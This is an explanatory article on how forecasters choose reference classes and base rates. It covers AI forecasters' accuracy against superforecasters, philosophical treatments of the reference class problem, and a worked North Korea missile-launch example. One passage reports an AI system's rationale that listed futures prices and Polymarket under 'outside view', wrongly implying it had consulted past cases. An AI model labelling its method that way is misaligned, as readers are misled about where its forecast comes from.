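# Reference class selection in AI-assisted forecasting

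## How forecasters use past cases, and how good AI forecasters are

Reference class selection is the step in forecasting where someone decides which past cases count as similar to the current one. Suppose a household wants to know whether its new kitchen will be ready by the date the builder promised. The builder finished eight of the last ten jobs on time, but only three in ten kitchens in the neighbourhood's old houses were ready when promised. The kitchen belongs to both groups, so the household could estimate the chance at 80% or 30%, depending on which record it uses.

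The set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar is the *reference class*, or comparison class. The *base rate* is the share of cases in that class in which the event happened, or, for events that recur, their frequency per unit of time. The household can quickly work out either base rate, but choosing the class is harder, and there is no general rule for doing so. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now forecast elections, wars and interest rates, which also requires choosing a reference class. Reference class selection in AI-assisted forecasting concerns how these systems and their users make that choice, how much the choice changes the forecast, and whether an outsider can check the choice for bias.

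### The outside view and the inside view

A forecaster takes the *outside view* when they start from the record of similar cases, and the *inside view* when they reason from the details and causes of the particular case. The household would be taking the inside view if it listed the cabinets still to arrive and asked the plumber about next week. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s, and Kahneman traced it to an embarrassing project of his own.

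In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes assembling a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had done from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average, though his written estimate had been as optimistic as the others. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later.

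Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not offer it as evidence for the outside view. He argues more generally that the method shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen". Fox's class consisted only of the teams he could recall on the spot.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department, gave the first technical account of forecasting from past cases. It separated "singular" information, or evidence about the particular case, from "distributional" information, or knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author and the plot are singular information and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. Kahneman and Tversky blamed this habit for the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate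 how long a project will take. Planners leave out mishaps such as a strike or a late delivery because each is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. A project with ten independent hazards of 10% each escapes all of them only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Records of how long past projects took include the delays from such mishaps, even those nobody can name in advance.

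Their remedy has five steps, and choosing a reference class is the first. The forecaster then estimates the spread of outcomes in the class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and moves the intuitive estimate toward the class average, moving it further when predictability is lower. If an editor's first impressions have never correlated with sales, the editor should forecast average sales for every manuscript. The choice of class therefore matters most when evidence about the case itself is weakest.

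Kahneman and Tversky wrote that "more often than not, the expert will think of several classes". A book, for example, can be compared with others by the same author, others on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general. The widest class gives the best-measured distribution but lumps unlike books together. The author's earlier books are the natural comparison but may include nothing like the new one. Kahneman and Tversky thought the same-topic class could be the best compromise in this example, and left the choice to judgment. They also admitted that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. Evidence from forecasting tournaments came decades later.

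The 1977 report used the terms "internal" and "external" approach. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) called the internal approach the "inside view" and applied the idea to decisions in organisations. They argued that decision makers forecast too optimistically because they treat each problem as unique, neglect statistics from the past and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

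### Scoring a forecast

Most research on forecasting accuracy uses *binary questions*, which resolve to yes or no by a fixed date under written criteria. Forecasters answer with a probability. A typical question, from the forecasting website Metaculus, was whether OpenAI would file for a public share offering before March 15, 2026.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. If the kitchen is late, the 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and the 30% forecast scores 0.09. If the kitchen is ready on time, the scores are 0.04 and 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

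*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run share of rainy days as the chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Calibration also doesn't settle which records the household should use. A forecaster who always used builders' records and another who always used neighbourhood records could both be well calibrated over hundreds of kitchens and still disagree by 50 percentage points about this household's kitchen.

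### What an AI forecaster is

An AI forecaster is a large language model, usually equipped with search tools and run through a fixed procedure, that returns probabilities for future events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes one from Cassi AI. The system first generates sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves material and keeps what is relevant and recent. Several models make forecasts from that material, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

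Builders often combine forecasts from several *runs*, or complete passes over the same question, because two runs can produce different forecasts. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament on Metaculus, sends each question through several news and research services in parallel and aggregates over multiple runs. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview, most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate them and cap the extremes. Recalibrating means correcting for a known bias. For example, if a system's 90% forecasts have come true only 80% of the time, the builder lowers them. After these steps, the published forecast may differ from any base rate that a single run found.

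Not every forecasting procedure calls for a base rate. Metaculus published the instructions that its in-house bots receive for binary questions. The model must write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and then a probability, bearing in mind that the world mostly changes slowly. The status quo is a sensible default, but it is not a count of past cases, and the instructions don't include that step. A model may still supply a reference class unprompted.

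### Where AI forecasters stand in December 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best humans on short-range questions with clear answers. Most of the evidence comes from two ongoing comparisons, which have different weaknesses.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues selected for their unusually accurate records. The institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), and projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, a little earlier than projected, the institute judged that several systems had likely reached parity. In one-sided tests of the hypothesis of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's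 system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values mean that the tests did not detect a difference in accuracy between the systems and the superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equally accurate.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported that by October superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's accuracy index and the best AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and untuned language models scored a little above 61. All of them were well short of the 100 that a perfect forecaster would score, while a forecaster who assigned 50% to every outcome would score 50. A forecaster who assigned 68.9% to the correct side of every question would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

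AI systems caught up first on the questions where past cases are easiest to count. ForecastBench generates its "dataset questions" from time series such as economic statistics and share prices. AI systems drew level on these in May. The institute notes that looking up data and establishing base rates helps with such questions, and this work suits language models. ForecastBench's "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system passed the superforecaster median on those only in July.

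The market scores are hard to interpret, though, because entrants can see the market's price. A system can score respectably by staying near that price, without weighing any past cases. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, counted 442 entrants that had scored worse than the price they received, and none that beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The *AIA Forecaster* technical report (2025) is more encouraging. On a harder set of market questions, its system did worse than the market consensus, but a blend of the two did better than the consensus alone, so the system was adding some information.

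ForecastBench's human baseline has also aged. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the baseline dates from July 2024 and comes from individuals who worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute adjusts statistically for the difference in questions, acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

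In FutureEval, the Metaculus series, ten professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same live questions as the bots, so the human baseline is not frozen. The bots cannot see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the Pros into another, using each team's median forecast on binary questions, and compares the teams question by question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, contains the latest figures. A score of zero means the teams performed equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

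| Season | Bot team's score against Pros, points per question | Statistically significant Pro win |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is tiny beside the variation from question to question (two-sided p = 0.935). Pros still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten. The result is also for a selected team of bots, and when Wilson pooled all 274, the score fell to −12.08. Someone who consults an arbitrary AI forecaster may therefore not get the accuracy of the best ten.

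Some earlier papers had claimed parity based on *backtesting*, which means scoring a forecaster on questions that have already resolved while withholding anything published after the forecast date. The Metaculus synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts those claims because later information often leaks into the test. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid that problem by asking about events that have not happened yet.

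In a November survey, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems. AI forecasters' accuracy remains unproven on conditional questions (such as what happens if a party wins), causal questions and forecasts of AI progress.

### Numbers without a visible starting point

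Until recently, a client who wanted a forecast of this quality had to hire a team of superforecasters, pay thousands of dollars and wait weeks, but could ask the team where its number came from. In July 2026, for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked an AI system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one interpreted the question.

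The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the three started from the same past cases. FutureSearch's summary lists these obstacles: the number of cold viruses, the project's tight timeline, people's reluctance to use preventive sprays, and the difficulty of measuring success. The closest it comes to a reference class is a remark that fifty years of vaccine efforts had failed. Campaigns to halve a common disease within fifteen years would be another class with a different base rate, but the summary doesn't give that rate.

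AI forecasts already reach readers who didn't ask for them. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. It also published the systems' *rationales*, the written reasoning that accompanies a forecast, which most readers of forecasts don't see.

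A rationale can help a great deal if it names the past cases. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks that AI systems can ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit historical base rates, because they can do in half an hour what would take him a week. This is a practitioner's judgment of what the systems can do, and nobody has yet measured how often they do it well. The labels in a rationale can also mislead. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US central bank's September 2025 decision on interest rates. Under "outside view", its rationale listed a tracker of futures prices and the prediction market Polymarket. Those are other people's current forecasts, but a reader who trusted the label would have thought the system had looked up past decisions. ForecastBench and FutureEval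 would not have detected the difference, because both score only the final probability.

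## Why no rule settles which past cases to count

If there were a rule for choosing the reference class, an outsider could check a forecast by applying it. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed such rules since the nineteenth century, but each leaves some cases undecided. Their attempts are still useful to forecasters because they show that some choices are worse than others.

### One case, many frequencies

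In *The Logic of Chance*, the Victorian logician John Venn pointed out that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to sixty-one. The insurer can look up survival rates for fifty-year-old Englishmen or for people with tuberculosis, and the two rates will be very different. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, named this the problem of the reference class.

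The problem can arise with only two classes. Suppose that a case belongs to both A and B, that neither class lies inside the other, and that the event happened in 80% of A and 30% of B. Each figure is a *conditional probability*, the probability of the event given that a case belongs to that class. Both can be accurate, but together they don't determine a single probability for this case. The probability that the kitchen will be ready therefore has no definite value until someone picks a class. More records of the same kind would make the two figures more precise, but the household would still have two figures.

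The household could look for kitchens that this builder fitted in old houses, but it can infer very little about those jobs from the two known figures. The builder may be the only one in town who can work with crooked walls, or may have earned a good record entirely in new flats.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives an example with more classes. An algorithm gives a risk score of 8 to Emily, a white 20-year-old woman. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women. Each figure is correct for its group, but someone who wants to know what the 8 means for Emily has to choose one. The 70% is tempting because it uses the most information about her.

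### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach similarly proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule explains why an insurer prefers the death rate of fifty-year-old smokers to that of adults in general.

Each detail added to a class's description removes some of the matching cases, until the only one left is the case being forecast, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Reichenbach's rule relies on the word "reliable" to stop the narrowing before then, but it doesn't specify where. The household's builder finished eight of ten jobs on time. By a standard formula for a 95% interval, that record is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%, which one forecaster might accept as reliable and another might not. The rule also doesn't settle which class to use when two merely overlap, as the builder's jobs and kitchens in old houses do, because neither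 class is narrower than the other.

Henry Kyburg, a philosopher who published a first version of his theory in 1961, gave each class an interval instead of a single figure. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 1986) describes a program that applied Kyburg's rules, and illustrates them with a baseball team, the New York Mets. Suppose the Mets win between 30% and 50% of their home games, but there are so few records of home games with a particular pitcher and batter that the interval for those games runs from 0 to 100%. The wide interval contains the narrow one, so the two classes don't conflict, and the forecaster uses the more precise figure from the broader class. If the specific games gave 10–60% and home games gave 40–80%, neither interval would contain the other, so the classes would conflict and the forecaster would use the narrower class. Kyburg's rules thus specify when to use a broader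 class with more data, which Reichenbach had left open.

Overlapping classes are still a problem. If home games give 40–80% and games with that batter give 30–70%, the intervals conflict and neither class contains the other. A forecaster who follows Kyburg can use neither and must look for another class, which usually supports only a weaker conclusion. For the kitchen, that class would be this builder's work in old houses. If there has been one such job, and it was late, the same formula gives an interval from 0 to about 79% for the chance of finishing on time. That interval reflects the evidence accurately but is too wide to be much help to a household deciding when to invite guests. The choice of class also depends on the confidence level the forecaster uses, since 99% intervals can agree where 90% intervals conflict.

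The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that a good reference class must be *homogeneous*, meaning that no relevant factor splits it into parts with different frequencies. A forecaster must therefore separate old houses from new ones if their on-time rates differ, but has no reason to split by the colour of the front door if that doesn't affect the rate.

Forecasters want such a class, but it is hard to know when they have one. Some factor always splits a class with mixed outcomes, because one can divide the jobs into those that finished on time and those that didn't. Hu makes a similar point about algorithms: for any predictor that makes mistakes, there is a group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong. Salmon's requirement must therefore cover only factors that a forecaster can know beforehand. Even then, the data support only a few splits. In a record of ten jobs, a factor that shifts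 the on-time rate by 20 points will usually go unnoticed. Hu concludes that choosing the narrowest class with all the relevant information and nothing extraneous is at best "a partial heuristic".

### Other theories of probability

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability that can usefully guide reasoning and decisions, not just frequentism, which defines probability as a frequency in a class.

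On the classical theory, for instance, one counts equally likely outcomes, but someone must first decide what the outcomes are. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) gives the example of tossing two coins. If one lists the outcomes by number of heads, there are three (none, one or two), and the chance of two heads is a third. If one also counts the order, there are four, and the chance is a quarter. The theory gives no reason to prefer either list. On the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and someone must decide which features belong to the set-up.

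The subjective theory treats probability as a person's degree of belief. In its most permissive form it avoids the problem, because any probability is acceptable if it is consistent with the person's other probabilities. But this form gives the household no reason to prefer 80% to 3%. Once the theory requires beliefs to reflect observed frequencies, the person has to choose which frequencies to use.

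Hájek separates two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version asks what the probability of a single case really is. Hájek answers that a probability always relates an event to a condition. John Smith has one probability of survival given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he has tuberculosis, and no further fact makes one of them *the* probability. The epistemological version asks which of these conditional probabilities someone should act on. Hájek concedes that this problem remains, since an insurer still has to set a premium. Forecasters face the same problem because they have to publish a number even though there is no true class that would settle the matter.

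### Conditioning on everything known

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them on evidence. Their quick answer to the epistemological problem is to use the probability given everything you know. The household knows the builder's record, the age of the house and the plumber's holiday dates. There is only one probability given all of that, so the household doesn't have to choose a class.

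The reply is right that ignoring a known fact needs a justification, but it only names the quantity the household wants, without supplying a value. A Mets forecaster may have records for home games with a given pitcher but none for those in which a given batter also played. The forecaster must then get the probability given all the evidence from something besides matching records. Even a Bayesian who learns from past games has to say which games count as the sample. Loui writes that Bayesians may have good answers to that, but "they are answers to the question of which reference class to use".

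Dawid, whose own view is close to the Bayesian one, shows that Bayesians still face the choice of which past cases to count. A Bayesian can apply a group's frequency to one member if they judge the members *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of the results makes no difference to the probabilities. Dawid's example is Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. If Karl's exams are exchangeable, the natural estimate of his risk of failing is his failure rate on other papers, say 10%. If the students are exchangeable, it is the failure rate of everyone who takes statistics, say 40%. A teacher can make both judgments and get two different risks for Karl, because the first estimate leaves out the difficulty of the paper and the second leaves out Karl's ability. A full analysis would estimate ability and difficulty together, and Dawid notes that the mathematics for this exists but is very hard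 to apply.

A Bayesian can draw on several classes instead of picking one and discarding the rest, an advantage that forecasters use when they pool narrow and broad classes. But two Bayesians with the same facts can start with different beliefs about which cases resemble each other, and end with different forecasts. When the data contain no close match, those starting beliefs largely determine the forecast. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a related argument about medicine, in response to a proposal that doctors should interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations matter, and that reinterpreting the probability doesn't remove it.

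### What a large stock of cases can settle

Statisticians have tried to make progress on this problem with data. Dawid asks what "the risk" that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months could mean. An insurer can match Sam with other people on age, sex, smoking and exercise, and their death rate is useful to know, but a different list of characteristics gives a different rate. Dawid sees no clear reason to expect the rate to settle, as the list grows, at a "deep" risk that reflects everything about Sam. There is also little chance of checking, in Dawid's view, because fewer and fewer people match until only Sam is left.

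Dawid then starts with forecasts for individuals and tests them against groups. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster says 50% every evening. The forecasts are right on average but fail badly on the odd-numbered days. A much stricter test requires the forecasts to match the frequency of rain in every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. Two forecasters with the same information who both pass this test must eventually agree. That almost fixes the probability of rain on each day, but only in an infinite run, because either forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass. Also, no general method produces forecasts that are sure to pass. Dawid concludes that no unambiguous solution exists, although forecasters can often make a practical choice of class and defend it as reasonable.

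*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives a result that holds for finite data. When two models often disagree, its procedure uses the disagreement to improve them. Suppose one forecaster relies on builders' records and another on the age of the house, and both have given probabilities for 1,000 kitchens with known outcomes. The procedure has five steps.

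1. Find the kitchens on which the forecasts differ by more than a chosen gap, say 10 percentage points. If there are very few, stop.
2. Separate the kitchens for which the builder-based forecast is higher from those for which it is lower, so that opposite differences don't cancel out.
3. In each group, compare each forecaster's average probability with the share of kitchens that were ready on time.
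4. Find the worst mismatch, taking into account both the size of the error and the size of the group. Shift that forecaster's probabilities for the group until their average is right.
5. Go back to step 1.

Suppose the two forecasters disagree about 200 kitchens, all fitted by punctual builders in old houses. The builder-based forecast is 80% for each and the house-based forecast is 30%. The forecasts are 50 points apart, so at least one must differ from the actual frequency by 25 points or more. Of the 200 kitchens, 120 were ready, or 60%. The house-based forecaster therefore adds 30 points to each of the 200 forecasts, which lowers that forecaster's Brier score over all 1,000 kitchens by 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. In the next round, the builder-based forecaster subtracts 20 points from each, which lowers that forecaster's score by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. Both now say 60% and are more accurate than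 before.

The rounds must end, because each correction lowers a Brier score by at least a fixed amount and no Brier score can fall below zero. The result also gives forecasters a reason not to rely too heavily on calibration. Both forecasters could have been well calibrated at the start, if errors on other kitchens offset their errors on these 200. But if they disagree often and by a lot, the data will show that at least one of them can improve.

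Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure produces agreement but does not guarantee truth. Weather records could not distinguish a place where every day has a 50% chance of rain from one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Similarly, 60% is the average for the 200 kitchens, but some of them may have been almost certain to be late.

The two models also don't have to agree about everyone. Suppose the procedure has brought them within one point of each other for 99% of people, and Kasey is in the other 1%. Roth and colleagues admit they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They suggest that, since such people are rare, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. Hu is less satisfied. Checking a model against more groups may make it more accurate, but as long as it makes errors, its scores will be off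 in some grouping, and a user still won't know which grouping should decide what Kasey's score means.

The procedure needs many comparable cases because every correction depends on a frequency measured among the cases where the models disagree. With 200 kitchens, the standard error of the measured 60% is about 3.5 points. With eight, it is about 17 points, and a forecaster might make a correction in the wrong direction. The cases must also be new to both models and come from the same population as the cases to be forecast. The number of cases required for Roth and colleagues' guarantee grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), where α is roughly the share of cases on which the models may still disagree and ε is the gap that counts as disagreement. If both are 0.1, this comes to 100,000 cases before constants and logarithmic terms, although later refinements that reuse the data reduce it to thousands.

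Hospitals and insurers may have records on that scale. Seymour Fox had only the textbook teams he could remember, and someone forecasting the arrival of human-level AI has no resolved cases. A forecaster could pool thousands of unrelated questions and run the procedure on those. The guarantee would then cover most questions in a similar mixture, but it would not settle which past cases suit any particular question.

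### The view that there is no problem

Höltgen (September 2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. No correct number exists apart from the method. Höltgen instead judges a method by whether it is calibrated on the sets of events that the user cares about, meaning that the probabilities for each set add up to the number of events in it that happen.

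Höltgen uses the example of an umbrella to show why this is enough for many decisions. Suppose carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of inconvenience, and being caught in the rain without one causes 3. A person should then carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecast probabilities add up to the number of rainy days, both for the days above 25% and for the days below, the total inconvenience the person expects over the season will equal the actual total, without their needing the true probability of rain on any given day.

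The same reasoning can justify different classes for different users. A company that pays compensation when this builder is late needs forecasts that are accurate on average across the builder's jobs, while one that insures renovations of old houses needs forecasts that are accurate on average across those renovations. The companies might give 80% and 30% for the household's kitchen, and each number would be right for that company's business.

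Höltgen applies this to a case Dawid raised. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traced the number to a genetics company's statement that people with a mutation in either of two genes have risks of "up to 87%" by age 70, and asked whether she was right to treat it as her own risk. Höltgen says she was, provided everyone understands that the risk depends on the method and is not a fact about her that the doctors discovered.

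This is a good answer for anyone who makes many similar decisions. It helps the household less, because its kitchen belongs to both companies' sets and it will fit only one kitchen. The household still has to choose the set on which forecasts should be calibrated. Höltgen acknowledges that rare, grave decisions, such as the choice of a cancer treatment, involve too few cases to hope for calibration. He recommends more caution there, and adds that a method's good record gives at least some reason to trust its next forecast.

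A good record is harder to get by luck if it covers many forecasts. If a method's probabilities are 20 points too high on average, Höltgen's bound implies that they would appear to be off by less than five points in at most about a tenth of samples of 200 forecasts, and in at most 0.4% of samples of 500. The bound applies if the sample fairly represents future forecasts. A record is also evidence about the method as a whole, so two methods with equally good records can still give different forecasts for the kitchen.

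### Which classes a forecaster can defend

Several reference classes can therefore be defensible for the same question, but many are not. As Reichenbach and Kyburg advised, a narrower class still replaces a broader one when it has plenty of cases and a clearly different frequency. If hundreds of records show that kitchens in old houses run late more often, the household can't reasonably use the rate for all kitchens in the country. A forecaster also can't define a class by its results, for example by counting the builder's jobs only from the start of a lucky streak. If forecasts based on one kind of class have missed in the same direction over many comparable cases, the forecaster needs to correct them or stop using that class.

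The builder's record and the record for old houses both pass these tests. A forecaster who says 80% and another who says 30% may each have made a defensible choice, and too few kitchens belong to both classes for the data to show yet which forecaster should change their forecast. The classes judged defensible for a question form its *admissible set*. Forecasters should draw up that set before they see which forecast each class implies, because someone who already wants the answer to be 80% will easily find reasons to prefer the builder's record.

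## How each choice about past cases changes the forecast

Forecasters with real questions usually face more choices than the household with the late kitchen, which had two records to choose between. In 2019, a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. Reasonable ways of counting past launches give forecasts from 8% to 46%, and a less careful one gives 96%. The forecasts vary this much even though North Korea's launches are public and easy to count, which should make the question suit the outside view.

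Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, quote two of the rationales. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another pointed out that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. That is a good place to start, but it isn't yet a base rate. To get from there to a probability, a forecaster has to make up to seven choices:

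1. the kind of case, such as ordinary stretches of time or earlier pauses in testing
2. the boundary, meaning which launches count
3. the time window, or how far back the record goes
4. the unit, such as missiles, days with a launch, or periods with at least one launch
5. the formula that turns a small count into a probability
6. the weight of each class, if there are several
7. the adjustment for what is particular about this case

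The counts below come from *North Korea Missile Launches 1984-Present*, a database kept by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It includes both failed and successful launches.

### What to count

The simplest approach is to divide the past into 102-day periods, the same length as the one in the question, and count how many contained a launch. The last medium-range or longer launch was on 28 November 2017, 569 days before the forecast window opened, so about 5.6 periods had passed without one.

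A forecaster could instead use earlier pauses as the past cases. Excluding satellite rockets, North Korea had gone at least 569 days without such a launch three times before, after launches in 1993, 2006 and 2009. Each time, the pause continued for at least another 102 days. The most recent one included the last two years of the rule of Kim Jong Il, Kim Jong Un's father, when the country launched no missiles at all, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korean Missile Test Activity Fact Sheet* (2023). Earlier pauses resemble the situation in June 2019 more closely than ordinary periods do, but there are only three of them.

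The question specifies medium range or longer, and David Wright, a missile expert quoted by VOA News, put medium range at 1,000 to 3,500 km. Satellite rockets are harder to classify because they share technology with long-range missiles. A similar question, Good Judgment Open's *Will North Korea launch an intercontinental ballistic missile before 1 January 2020?* (2018), needed a clarification after someone asked whether satellite launches would count. Between March 2012 and June 2019, 10 of the 26 periods contained a medium-range or longer missile launch. Including satellite rockets raises the count to 12.

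The choice of database also affects which past cases are counted. NTI's *The CNS North Korea Missile Test Database* includes only missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, which excludes smaller weapons such as rocket artillery. This exclusion makes little difference here, but it could matter a lot for a question about launches of any kind.

The time window has the largest effect. The 26 periods since March 2012 cover nearly all of Kim Jong Un's rule up to the forecast, and 38% of them contained a launch. Going back to April 1984 gives 126 periods, but only 16 of them (13%) contained a launch, partly because North Korea had few such missiles in the early decades. In 2016 and 2017, North Korea launched missiles on 23 days, or about one day in every 32.

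Starting the record at the last launch guarantees a count of zero, so a forecaster who does this needs a reason for the date besides the absence of launches since then. There was one in this case, because diplomacy intensified in 2018 and led to a halt in testing, as Snyder's *North Korean Missile Tests* describes. A forecaster could start the record in April 2018, when Kim announced that he no longer needed certain tests, and use about 425 days instead of 569.

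The last choice before doing any arithmetic is which unit to count. North Korea fired four missiles on 6 March 2017, presumably as the result of one decision. Counting missiles gives 35 since March 2012, while counting launch days gives 27. That averages about one launch day per 102-day period, but 16 of the 26 periods had none, because 23 of the launch days fell in 2016 and 2017. For a question about whether there will be any launch in 102 days, I would count the periods with at least one launch, although this treats a period with six launches the same as a period with one.

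### From a small count to a probability

The current pause contains no launches, so its raw base rate is 0%, but few forecasters would rule out a launch after nineteen months without one. The usual remedy is *Laplace's rule of succession*. If an event happened in s of n trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one more success and one more failure. The rule assumes that every chance between 0 and 100% was equally likely before any data came in. With no launches in 5.6 periods, it gives 1/7.6, or about 13%.

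The Jeffreys version adds half a success and half a failure, which makes the formula (s + ½)/(n + 1) and gives 0.5/6.6, or about 8%. Its prior puts more weight on chances near 0 and 100%. There is too little data here to tell which prior is better, but with 10 launches in 26 periods, both formulas give 39%.

Laplace's rule also depends on what counts as a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in ten years and want the chance of at least one in the next ten. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 1/3, while Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. They have the same evidence, but Byron's prior implied a 10/11 chance of an earthquake in any decade, while Ada's implied 1/2.

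Sevilla and Erdil's solution removes the need to divide time into trials. After a time T without an event, the chance of at least one event in the next time t is 1 − 1/(1 + t/T). For the North Korean pause, that is 102/671, or 15%. They warn that the formula works poorly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

If events happen independently at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−rate × time). At the 2016–17 rate, the expected number of launch days in the window is 23/731 × 102 = 3.2, and the chance of at least one is 96%. At the average rate since March 2012, the expected number is 1.04 and the chance is 65%. Counting periods over the same years gave 39%. The formula gives a higher chance because it assumes a steady rate, whereas the launches clustered in 2016 and 2017.

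| Past cases | Count | Formula | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pause | 0 of 5.6 periods | Jeffreys | 8% |
| Current pause | 0 of 5.6 periods | Laplace | 13% |
| Current pause | 0 launches in 569 days | Time-invariant Laplace | 15% |
| Earlier pauses of at least 569 days | 0 of 3 ended in the next 102 days | Laplace | 20% |
| All periods since April 1984 | 16 of 126 | Laplace | 13% |
| Periods since March 2012 | 10 of 26 | Laplace | 39% |
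| The same, with satellite rockets | 12 of 26 | Laplace | 46% |
| Launch days since March 2012 | 27 in 2,652 days | Steady rate | 65% |
| Launch days in 2016–17 | 23 in 731 days | Steady rate | 96% |

The first seven rows are defensible. The 65% figure depends on an assumption that the record doesn't support, and the 96% figure also leaves out the nineteen months closest to the forecast.

Even when the formula is automated, someone has to enter the date on which the record begins. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasting platform has a "bot" profile that applies a daily version of Laplace's rule to any question. For the North Korea question, its formula gives 16% if the record begins on 28 November 2017, and 66% if it begins in March 2012 and includes the 27 launch days since then.

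### Weights and adjustments

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on one class can average several. Weighting the current pause (13%) and Kim's rule since 2012 (39%) equally gives 26%. Putting three-quarters of the weight on the pause gives 20%. The forecaster chooses the weights by judging how likely it is that the 2018 diplomacy changed North Korea's behaviour for good, because the launch counts don't determine them.

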